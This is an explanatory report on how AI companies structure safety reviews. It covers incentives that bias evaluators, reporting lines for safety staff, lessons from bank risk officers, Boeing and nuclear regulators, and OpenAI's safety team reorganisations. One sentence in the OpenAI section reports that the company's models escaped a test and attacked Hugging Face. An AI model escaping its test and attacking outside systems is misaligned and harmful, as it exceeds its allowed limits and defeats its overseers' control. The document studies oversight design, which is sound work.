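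Two evaluators who disagree about a test may get more out of the method, because they can have an answer within days. If one thinks the score of nine shows real ability and the other blames leaked solutions, they could agree on a fresh set of tasks and each write down beforehand what score would change her mind. If no score would, they have learned that they disagree about something other than the test, and the leadership should know that too.

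### Which method for which step?

The table ranks six methods by the strength of the evidence that they improve decisions. The order is a judgement, because the studies measured different things and nobody appears to have compared all six.

| Method | Evidence | Where it fits in a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Written estimates before discussion | Many experiments with known answers | Before every review meeting |
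| Authentic dissent | Several experiments on decisions and reading choices | Choosing who reviews the evidence and who speaks first |
| Devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry | Many experiments, but authentic dissent did better in direct comparisons | In the meeting, if everyone agrees |
| Premortem | Experiments on confidence and the reasons people give | While the team can still change the safeguards or launch plan |
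| Red team | Mostly individual cases | Once there is a full draft of the safety case |
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk | One small project with no comparison group | When two evaluators keep disagreeing and need to choose the next test |

In most of these experiments, everyone wanted the right answer and nobody lost anything when the group found it, but a safety review may include people who have promised customers a launch date. Written estimates are probably the best protection in such a review, because they record what each person believed before hearing what the others wanted. A team with five days left has little reason to skip them, since they take only a few minutes, while a red team would have to start weeks earlier.

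## How do money, deadlines and competition bend safety judgements?

Staff at an AI company may gain from one answer to a safety question. Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical hacking test gets a bonus if the model comes out on Tuesday. She might believe there is a 30% chance that the model has reached the critical level, but report 10%. She might instead persuade herself that 10% is right. Or her manager might never order the rerun with better tools, so nobody has a reason to revise the 5% estimate.

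The threat of punishment might stop someone from reporting a number they don't believe. It would not help if they believed the number, and if nobody ran the test, there would be no false report to punish.

### A bonus for the release date

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, employees shift their effort to those tasks and neglect the rest.

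Suppose the evaluator has ten days to divide between launch work, such as finishing the documents a release needs, and probing the model for flaws. She takes pride in both, but a little less in each extra day. The first day on either task is worth 10 points to her, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, so she spends five days on each. Launch work brings the release date forward. The company can measure that date but not how well she probes, so it pays her a bonus for each day of launch work. The last column assumes that the model has a serious flaw and that each day of probing has a 20% chance of finding it.

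| Bonus per day of launch work | Days of launch work | Days of probing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 4 points | 7 | 3 | 49% |
| 8 points | 9 | 1 | 20% |

She can earn the bonus without lying. If she misses the flaw, she can truthfully write "we found no serious flaws" whether she spent five days probing or one.

The company can't easily fix this with a second bonus. If it paid for days of probing, she could run easy tests all week, and if it paid for each flaw, she could report trivial ones. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary even for work it can measure, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. People may work less without a bonus, though, which the example ignores by fixing the total at ten days.

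A deadline can have the same effect without any bonus. Anthropic used to reassess its models' dangerous capabilities at least every three months. It explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it moved to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Far more people can check whether a team tested on time than can judge how well it tested.

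### Pollution readings just under the limit

Some of the best evidence that incentives change what people report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the environmental regulator. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

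The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

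Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered in a narrow band just below the limit.

| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
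| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

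The experiment can't show how much the change of payer achieved by itself, because the researchers introduced it together with the rechecks, the random assignment and the higher fee. They argue that the parts support each other. Without rechecks, for instance, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. The regulator had also cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so the owners had good reason to clean up once the reports became reliable.

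Finance offers a parallel. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business.

The rechecks would be the easiest measure for an AI company to copy. If outsiders repeated a random fifth of all tests, an evaluator who skewed ten results would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one of them repeated. Rechecking works better for a score on twenty hacking tasks than for her estimate of 30%, because a second team can rerun the tasks but nobody can measure the true probability.

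### Paid to be right, and still biased

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false. A more troubling possibility for a safety team is that people honestly come to believe what suits their employer. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

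Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The gap appeared even though the auditors had reason to be on guard, since they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form mentioned bias.

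In a second experiment, 56 ordinary volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.13 million.

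Some advisers received a flat fee, so they gained nothing by favouring their client, but their private estimates were not significantly less biased than those of the other advisers. Moore and colleagues concluded that the relationship with the client mattered more than the money. That is plausible, but the study had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay. The advisers had also given their clients a valuation beforehand, and may have wanted to be consistent with it. An evaluator who has told the product team that a model "looks fine" is in a similar position.

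In a third experiment, the researchers let advisers bet that their private estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Fifty-seven per cent took the bet, but only 25% of all advisers were that close. People may know they are biased and still correct far too little, so telling evaluators to watch out for bias is unlikely to be enough.

It may help if people read the evidence before they learn which side they are on. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit. When the students knew their roles before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. A safety team could give test results to a reviewer from another project without telling her which model they came from or when it is due for release. This would be hard in a small company where everyone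 knows the schedule.

### Testing comes last

A company may also never ask the question, and tight schedules make this likely. Evaluators can't finish testing a model before the developers finish building it. Suppose the plan leaves ten days for testing, but the developers finish six days late and the launch date stays the same, so the evaluators have only four days. If they have a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw on each day of testing, their chance of finding it before launch falls from 89% to 59%, without anyone having decided to take more risk.

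Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, based on interviews with employees, that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

Some questions also take longer to answer than the industry takes to build a better model. Anthropic (2026) gives biological weapons as an example in its explanation of that year's new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A company in this position could easily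 stop commissioning slow studies and rely on quick tests that can't settle the question.

A company also has less reason to investigate whether a model is dangerous when the answer could be expensive. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic thinks this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Even so, in May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for some models although it was unsure whether they had crossed the threshold.

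### When everyone owns shares

A launch can affect the wealth of staff who hold equity, even if they get no bonus. Anthropic has announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public. An evaluator with shares worth $2 million would lose $20,000 if a delay lowered the company's value by 1%.

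That may not be enough to make her lie. The greater danger is that her manager, the head of safety and the chief executive all have a stake in the same outcome. As with the optimistic traders in Google's prediction market, averaging their opinions won't remove a bias they share.

A planned share offering adds pressure both to play down safety problems and to disclose them. Bad news about an important model costs a company most just before investors decide what to pay for its shares. However, a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about material risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. This gives managers a reason to be honest about what they know, but it may also make them reluctant to find out more or to put their doubts in writing.

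Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers of its risk reports, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It has no such rule for the employees who draft the reports or the executives who approve them. A company could pay its own evaluators in cash or in a diversified fund instead of company stock, although this might make them harder to recruit.

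Staff who would lose their shares under the rule would probably object. They might be right, but they are not neutral judges of it. Carnegie Mellon University describes research that found motivated bias in how physicians and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest policies. Loewenstein, who worked on the study, said that both industries had generally made their own rules. AI companies also write their own safety frameworks.

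### Could a lone pause make the world less safe?

Competition can influence a safety judgement even if nobody involved cares about money. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can argue that keeping up with them is good for safety. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

That commitment always had an exception. GovAI points out that the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But many people thought the commitment was binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them.

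Anthropic argues that a lone pause would let the least careful companies set the pace and leave careful developers unable to do safety research. It adds that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers its own highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

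Suppose the careful company's models carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' models together carry 5%, for a total of about 7%. Pausing removes the company's 2%, so it makes the world less safe only if it pushes the rivals' risk above about 7%. That could happen if the rivals hired the company's researchers or no longer felt pressure to match its safeguards. Their risk could also fall if the pause alarmed governments into acting or if the rivals slowed down because nobody was close behind them.

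Anthropic describes how pausing alone could backfire but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. The people best placed to estimate it work for the company, and the experiments with advisers suggest that they would sincerely lean towards the answer that favours their employer. Every rival can reason the same way, so if five companies each believe they are the most careful, all five can conclude that they should continue.

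Critics object that competition is now part of the safety standard. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It makes no promise to delay when it is level with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. A dangerous model does not become safer because a rival's model is dangerous too. And if a careful company moves as fast as careless ones, it is less clear why the world needs it to keep competing.

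The evidence about competitors may also be hard to get. If there were five competitors and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 17% chance of getting strong evidence about all five.

Anthropic has responded partly by requiring itself to make this reasoning visible. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in other situations too.

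GovAI expects a pause to cause more alarm than a report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies release. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even so, it prefers an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, and it doubted before the change that Anthropic would pause. It also notes that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

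The new policy probably makes it easier for an evaluator to report that a model is dangerous, because her finding no longer threatens to stop the company, but for the same reason it may achieve less. Whether the change is an improvement depends mostly on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, which nobody can now test. The company can still keep competition out of her estimate, even if competition influences its decision. Evaluators could record the absolute risk from a model before they see any comparison with rivals, and the leadership could add the comparison afterwards under its own name.

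### When does care pay?

Commercial success can also support safety work. Revenue pays for researchers and computing power, and a company that builds the most capable models can study their dangers directly. Anthropic says its original safety policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Such policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. This might not have happened if Anthropic had been too small for its rivals to notice.

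Customers reward safety work when they can see it and would suffer without it. A bank choosing a model has good reason to avoid one that leaks its clients' data, so a developer can make money by preventing leaks. But the bank can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be its clients. The Gujarat experiment suggests that reliable inspection can change this, since plant owners cut pollution once the regulator could trust the reports.

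For the largest risks, however, the company's own potential losses don't deter it enough. Suppose an early release would raise a company's value by 1% but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would destroy the company. Its shareholders would expect to lose only 0.1%, so they would favour release. If the accident also did outsiders damage worth 100 times the company's value, the expected harm to them would be 10% of its value, or ten times the gain. Lawsuits after the accident could not cover the damage, because the company can't pay more than it has. A regulator could change the incentive by fining companies for skipped tests or missing safeguards, which it can detect before anything goes wrong.

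## Does it matter whom safety staff report to?

Fines and lawsuits act on a company as a whole. An individual evaluator feels the company's interests mainly through her manager. In the invented hacking test, he could make her next year unpleasant without ever asking her to change a score. His own incentives depend on where the company has put its safety staff, and there are three basic designs:

- Safety staff work inside a research or product team, and their manager also answers for the launch date.
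- Safety staff form a separate department, whose head reports to an executive.
- Safety staff answer to the board of directors, which appoints their head and sets their budget.

### Noticing a problem and holding on to it

An evaluator inside the research team reads the training logs, hears the engineers' concerns and can suggest a fix months before launch, when it is still easy to make. An evaluator who reports to the board gets the model later and may see only what the researchers show her. But her manager loses nothing if the launch is delayed, so she can more easily stand by an unwelcome finding.

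Suppose the embedded evaluator notices 90% of serious problems, but only half of her findings get past her managers intact. The leadership then hears about 45% of the problems. It hears about the same share if the independent evaluator notices half of them and 90% of her findings get through. If the company employs both, and one evaluator's success in reporting a problem doesn't depend on the other's, the leadership hears about 70%.

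A company could do better still by letting the embedded evaluator send her findings up the independent line. If she continues to notice 90% of the problems and 90% of her findings get through, the leadership learns of 81% of the problems. But the engineers might become more guarded around someone who reports elsewhere. If she then noticed only 70% of the problems, the leadership would learn of 63%, which is worse than employing both evaluators. NASA gives some of its engineers a second, independent reporting line, which the next section describes.

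### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies combine the designs in a model called the three lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, explains how AI companies could use it. In his description, the first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are also responsible for managing its risks. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, advises them and challenges their work. Both lines report to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

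In the hacking example, the research lead is in the first line and would be responsible for dealing with the score of nine. Someone in the second line would ask why the summary for the leadership left it out. An internal auditor might review the last ten launches, count how many odd results never reached the leadership, and report the number to the board. She probably wouldn't work on the case itself that week.

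"Internal audit" here means a permanent team dedicated to auditing the company, not just any check that a company runs on itself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such a team could find risk procedures that don't work in practice, give directors information that management has not filtered, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warns that it slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its usefulness is limited by its auditors' ability to spot weak procedures.

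In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 audit heads at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that had not had an audit, though their perceptions may not reflect a real decline.

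Critics cited by Schuett say that the second line is often too close to the people who make the profits and lacks the expertise to challenge them. Its staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can also lead everyone to assume that someone else is in charge. These problems could easily arise at an AI company, where the people who understand a model best are usually the ones who built it.

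Internal audit also works slowly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could arrive three launches late. Tests of a particular model go out of date quickly, but rules about who may approve a release or override an objection change less often. Auditors could therefore check those rules once a year and leave model testing to faster teams. AI companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, though the code lets them choose who.

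### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 offers a rough test of whether reporting lines matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how 372 North American banks were run in 2006 with how they performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and return on equity than the others, while banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

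Most other measures of how the banks governed risk made no significant difference. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk officer on the executive board, so comparisons between risk officers are based on far fewer banks than the full sample.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system. They built an index of how much importance each bank gave its risk managers and how well its board oversaw risk. They measured each bank's "tail risk" as the average loss on its shares over their worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen days a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the financial crisis, fewer bad loans and better returns.

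Neither study shows that changing whom a risk officer reports to makes a bank safer, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more standing. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 10% in a crisis, while the other half are aggressive and lose 30%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the aggressive ones have their risk officer report to the board, banks with that reporting line will lose 14% on average and the rest 26%, even if the reporting line itself has no effect.

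Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this objection by following banks from 1995 to 2010 and comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any difference in caution that never changes. Tail risk was still lower in the year after a bank scored higher on the index. But after a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that this could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

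Their data also suggest that a bank's culture matters. Banks that took heavy losses in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, so the losses did not lead them to catch up.

Both studies mainly measured outcomes for the banks and their shareholders, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the company. Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and sometimes did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed for risks that looked good for shareholders. Reporting directly to the board protects unwelcome safety findings only if the directors want to hear them.

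### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, cannot check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking for it. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. The FAA had previously appointed them and they had answered to its engineers, but from 2009 Boeing selected them and they answered to Boeing managers.

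Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House of Representatives committee investigated how the aircraft won approval and published its final report in September 2020. A whistleblower had given the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

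The committee also described a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff decided to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. That person may have felt pressure, or may have come to see the question as a Boeing colleague would. The experiments with auditors in the previous section make the second explanation plausible.

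In 2019, Boeing had engineers throughout the company start reporting to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units. The head of a new safety organisation, which took over the unit of authorised employees, reported to both the chief engineer and a safety committee of the board. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that barred managers from interfering with authorised employees and gave the FAA a say in who was authorised.

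These changes seem to have helped, but they did not solve the problem. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes first in a layoff. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that an employee outside the unit had pressed an authorised colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery date, although the colleague had judged that the plane did not meet the standards.

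Boeing is a single case in which many things went wrong, including mistakes at the FAA and a rush to compete with Airbus, so it can't show how much the reporting line contributed to the crashes. The panel's finding about pay is still useful to a safety team. Evaluators who report to the board aren't independent if a product manager still takes part in their performance reviews.

### When the company keeps redrawing the chart

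Technology companies employed people to work on the harm their products might do long before they had teams for catastrophic risk. In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many said their companies acted only under outside pressure and rewarded other kinds of work. In 2023, David Widder and colleagues reported on a survey of 115 people who build software and interviews with 21. They found that people with ethical concerns often lacked the power to resolve them, especially if they depended on their job for income or a visa.

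In a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Product launches took priority over ethics work, whose value was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also meant that ethics staff kept losing the contacts and knowledge they needed to influence product teams. As individuals, they had to persuade colleagues and take the risk of annoying them.

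In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024), the journalist Casey Newton described what often happened next. At Meta, Google and Twitter, he wrote, enthusiasm for such teams faded and some members spoke out. The company then dissolved the team in a reorganisation and announced that its work was now everyone's responsibility.

Nobody appears to have published a similar interview study of the staff who test AI models for catastrophic risks. The older studies mostly concern harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and today's safety staff may have more influence because several companies have promised in writing to act on the results of their tests. The finding about reorganisations is still relevant to OpenAI, which has changed its safety teams many times.

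| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolves Superalignment, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than people, after both its leaders leave |
| October 2024 | Closes AGI Readiness when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| April 2025 | Says that several teams now share its preparedness work |
| February 2026 | Disbands Mission Alignment after 16 months |
| July 2026 | Puts its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety |
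| August 2026 | Denies a report that it has disbanded the Preparedness team |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of 20% of the company's computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received what the company had promised. The team was fairly independent on paper, but it could not run its experiments unless other people gave it computing power.

OpenAI moved towards the embedded design in July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that a safety team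 inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

Both claims can be true, since getting involved earlier helps staff notice problems and independence helps them stand by their findings. Much depends on Glaese, because someone responsible for both research progress and safety has to settle conflicts between the two before they reach anyone else. The leadership may then never learn that her teams disagreed.

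The August dispute over the Preparedness team may be partly about wording, since OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle its work. OpenAI says these staff report to Jain, who reports to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The arrangement wasn't entirely new. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that the company had distributed its preparedness work across teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

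CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the August change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW gives the best argument for his side, that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed away without anyone acting on them. But it also points out that no single team now has a view of all the risks. That could matter for a risk that spans several areas, such as a model that is only moderately good at biology and at hacking but could combine them to steal a dangerous design from a laboratory.

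Later events at OpenAI don't settle whether reporting lines matter. In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run, and it later held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, so the company can halt projects under the new structure. But it has not said who made the August decision, or whether safety staff had to overcome opposition to get it. OpenAI's models also escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, but OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July, within days of Chen's memo, so it is poor evidence about the new structure.

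David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the company's approach to safety. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that this approach "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". If he is right, changing whom safety staff report to would achieve little by itself. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

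The company seems to have kept the same structure since then. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026, and none of their titles announced another reorganisation. Stability would have some value in itself, because if the structure stayed the same for three years, evaluators could learn whom to call and what the company had promised. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it had been hard to find out what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises and who was responsible.

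### Who can stop a launch?

An evaluator's reporting line determines who hears from her first, but someone else decides whether to release the model. The table compares the formal arrangements at three companies.

| | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The company's leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the board |
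| Google DeepMind | Safety staff and internal review councils | Launch Review forum | Google's management and the board of its parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | Evaluators and other staff who comment on the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

In April 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the company planned to rotate the group's leadership every year. Rotation brings in fresh opinions, but a chair who will soon need another job at the company may hesitate to make enemies. OpenAI's published framework did not name the other members, so outsiders could not tell how many of them had a stake in the launches they reviewed.

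OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more independence. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and chief executive Sam Altman left it in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee can halt a release even if the company's safety framework would allow it. Of the three designs, this comes closest to a safety function that answers to the board, but the committee is made up of directors, and the evaluators still report to management.

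Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company. Schuett noted in 2022 that big technology companies already seemed to have internal audit teams, although these often neglected AI's risks to society. Google could therefore add AI to the work of auditors who already answer to the board, while a younger company would have to build the team from scratch. But a concern about one model has to pass through more levels of management before it reaches Alphabet's directors, who also oversee search, advertising and self-driving cars.

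Anthropic gives a named person responsibility for its safety policy, so staff know who should act. But this person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is not the kind of risk officer that did well in the bank study. In 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had technical knowledge and authority that a compliance manager might lack, but he also helped lead the research whose risks he had to judge, and he shared the decision with the chief executive. Separation from the company's financial interests comes higher up, through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board.

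At all three companies, the people who make the first decision are also accountable for the company's progress, while the people who oversee them work part-time and depend on what they are told. Schuett argues that this is why non-executive directors need an independent ally inside the company. OpenAI's committee can halt Tuesday's launch only if somebody tells it about the score of nine by Monday. A company could let its head of safety write to the directors without going through the chief executive, and require the directors' consent before dismissing or moving her. The directors would have to read some warnings that proved unfounded, but they would also find out when a head of safety was about to leave and could ask her why.

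## How have nuclear, space and diplomatic agencies handled dissent, and did it work?

A head of safety who can write to the directors gains little if nobody has to reply. A dissent channel is a formal route that puts a staff member's disagreement on record and entitles them to an answer. NASA, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, have long experience with such channels. Their rules and some of the results are public.

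### Two ways to object at the nuclear regulator

At the NRC, anyone who helped write or review a draft document can object to it by filing a non-concurrence. Once the agency has taken a position, an engineer can object by filing a Differing Professional Opinion. In the invented hacking case, the evaluator would file a non-concurrence if a draft report left out the score of nine, or a Differing Professional Opinion if the company had already declared the model safe to release.

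The rules in NRC (2023) take a Differing Professional Opinion through six steps:

1. The engineer normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she files a form that sets out the agency's position, her own view, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and alternatives.
2. A programme manager in another office screens the form within 10 business days, and may spend 10 more looking for an informal solution.
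3. The agency appoints a panel within another 10 days, normally of three employees. A senior person chairs it, usually from outside the office concerned, and one member should come from the engineer's own list of names. Nobody on it should have authority over her or, if possible, have helped to form the position she disputes.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her and reports within 75 business days. It should ignore her qualifications and possible motives.
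5. The director of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's advice does not bind him.
6. She can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if her case concerns an office that reports to them. The appeal should take no more than 77 business days, and its result is final.

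The first five steps add up to 135 business days, a little over six months. When the case closes, the engineer can ask to have the file made public, and managers decide how much to release. She still has to carry out work that follows from a decision she opposes.

The panel is fairly independent, but the director who makes the first decision runs the office whose position the engineer is challenging. Someone outside that office decides only if the engineer appeals. The rule about motives would be useful in an AI company, where colleagues can easily dismiss an objection because they consider the person raising it a pessimist.

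### Did the objectors suffer for it?

Few people use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for filing a Differing Professional Opinion. NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004 and 24 decisions. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, seven said that the agency had fully considered them, and six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey missed anyone who had left, including anyone who left because of how the agency treated them.

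People who had filed non-concurrences gave a much worse account in the same year. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey in which three quarters of them reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

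An employee who gets a poor review after filing an objection may have been punished for it or may have performed poorly. An internal study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that the agency's inspector general looked into claims of retaliation in 2010. The inspector general confirmed several cases in which a filer's rating fell in the next review period, but could not establish that the objection was the reason. The rules forbid managers to punish a filer but allow "unrelated" personnel action, and an outsider often can't tell the two apart.

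The study also collected surveys of the whole staff. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but did not change significantly after 2009. In 2015, about a third of staff believed that using either procedure would harm a career, and about half didn't know. Roughly 15% said they would be unwilling to use the procedures, and 82% of those cited fear of negative consequences.

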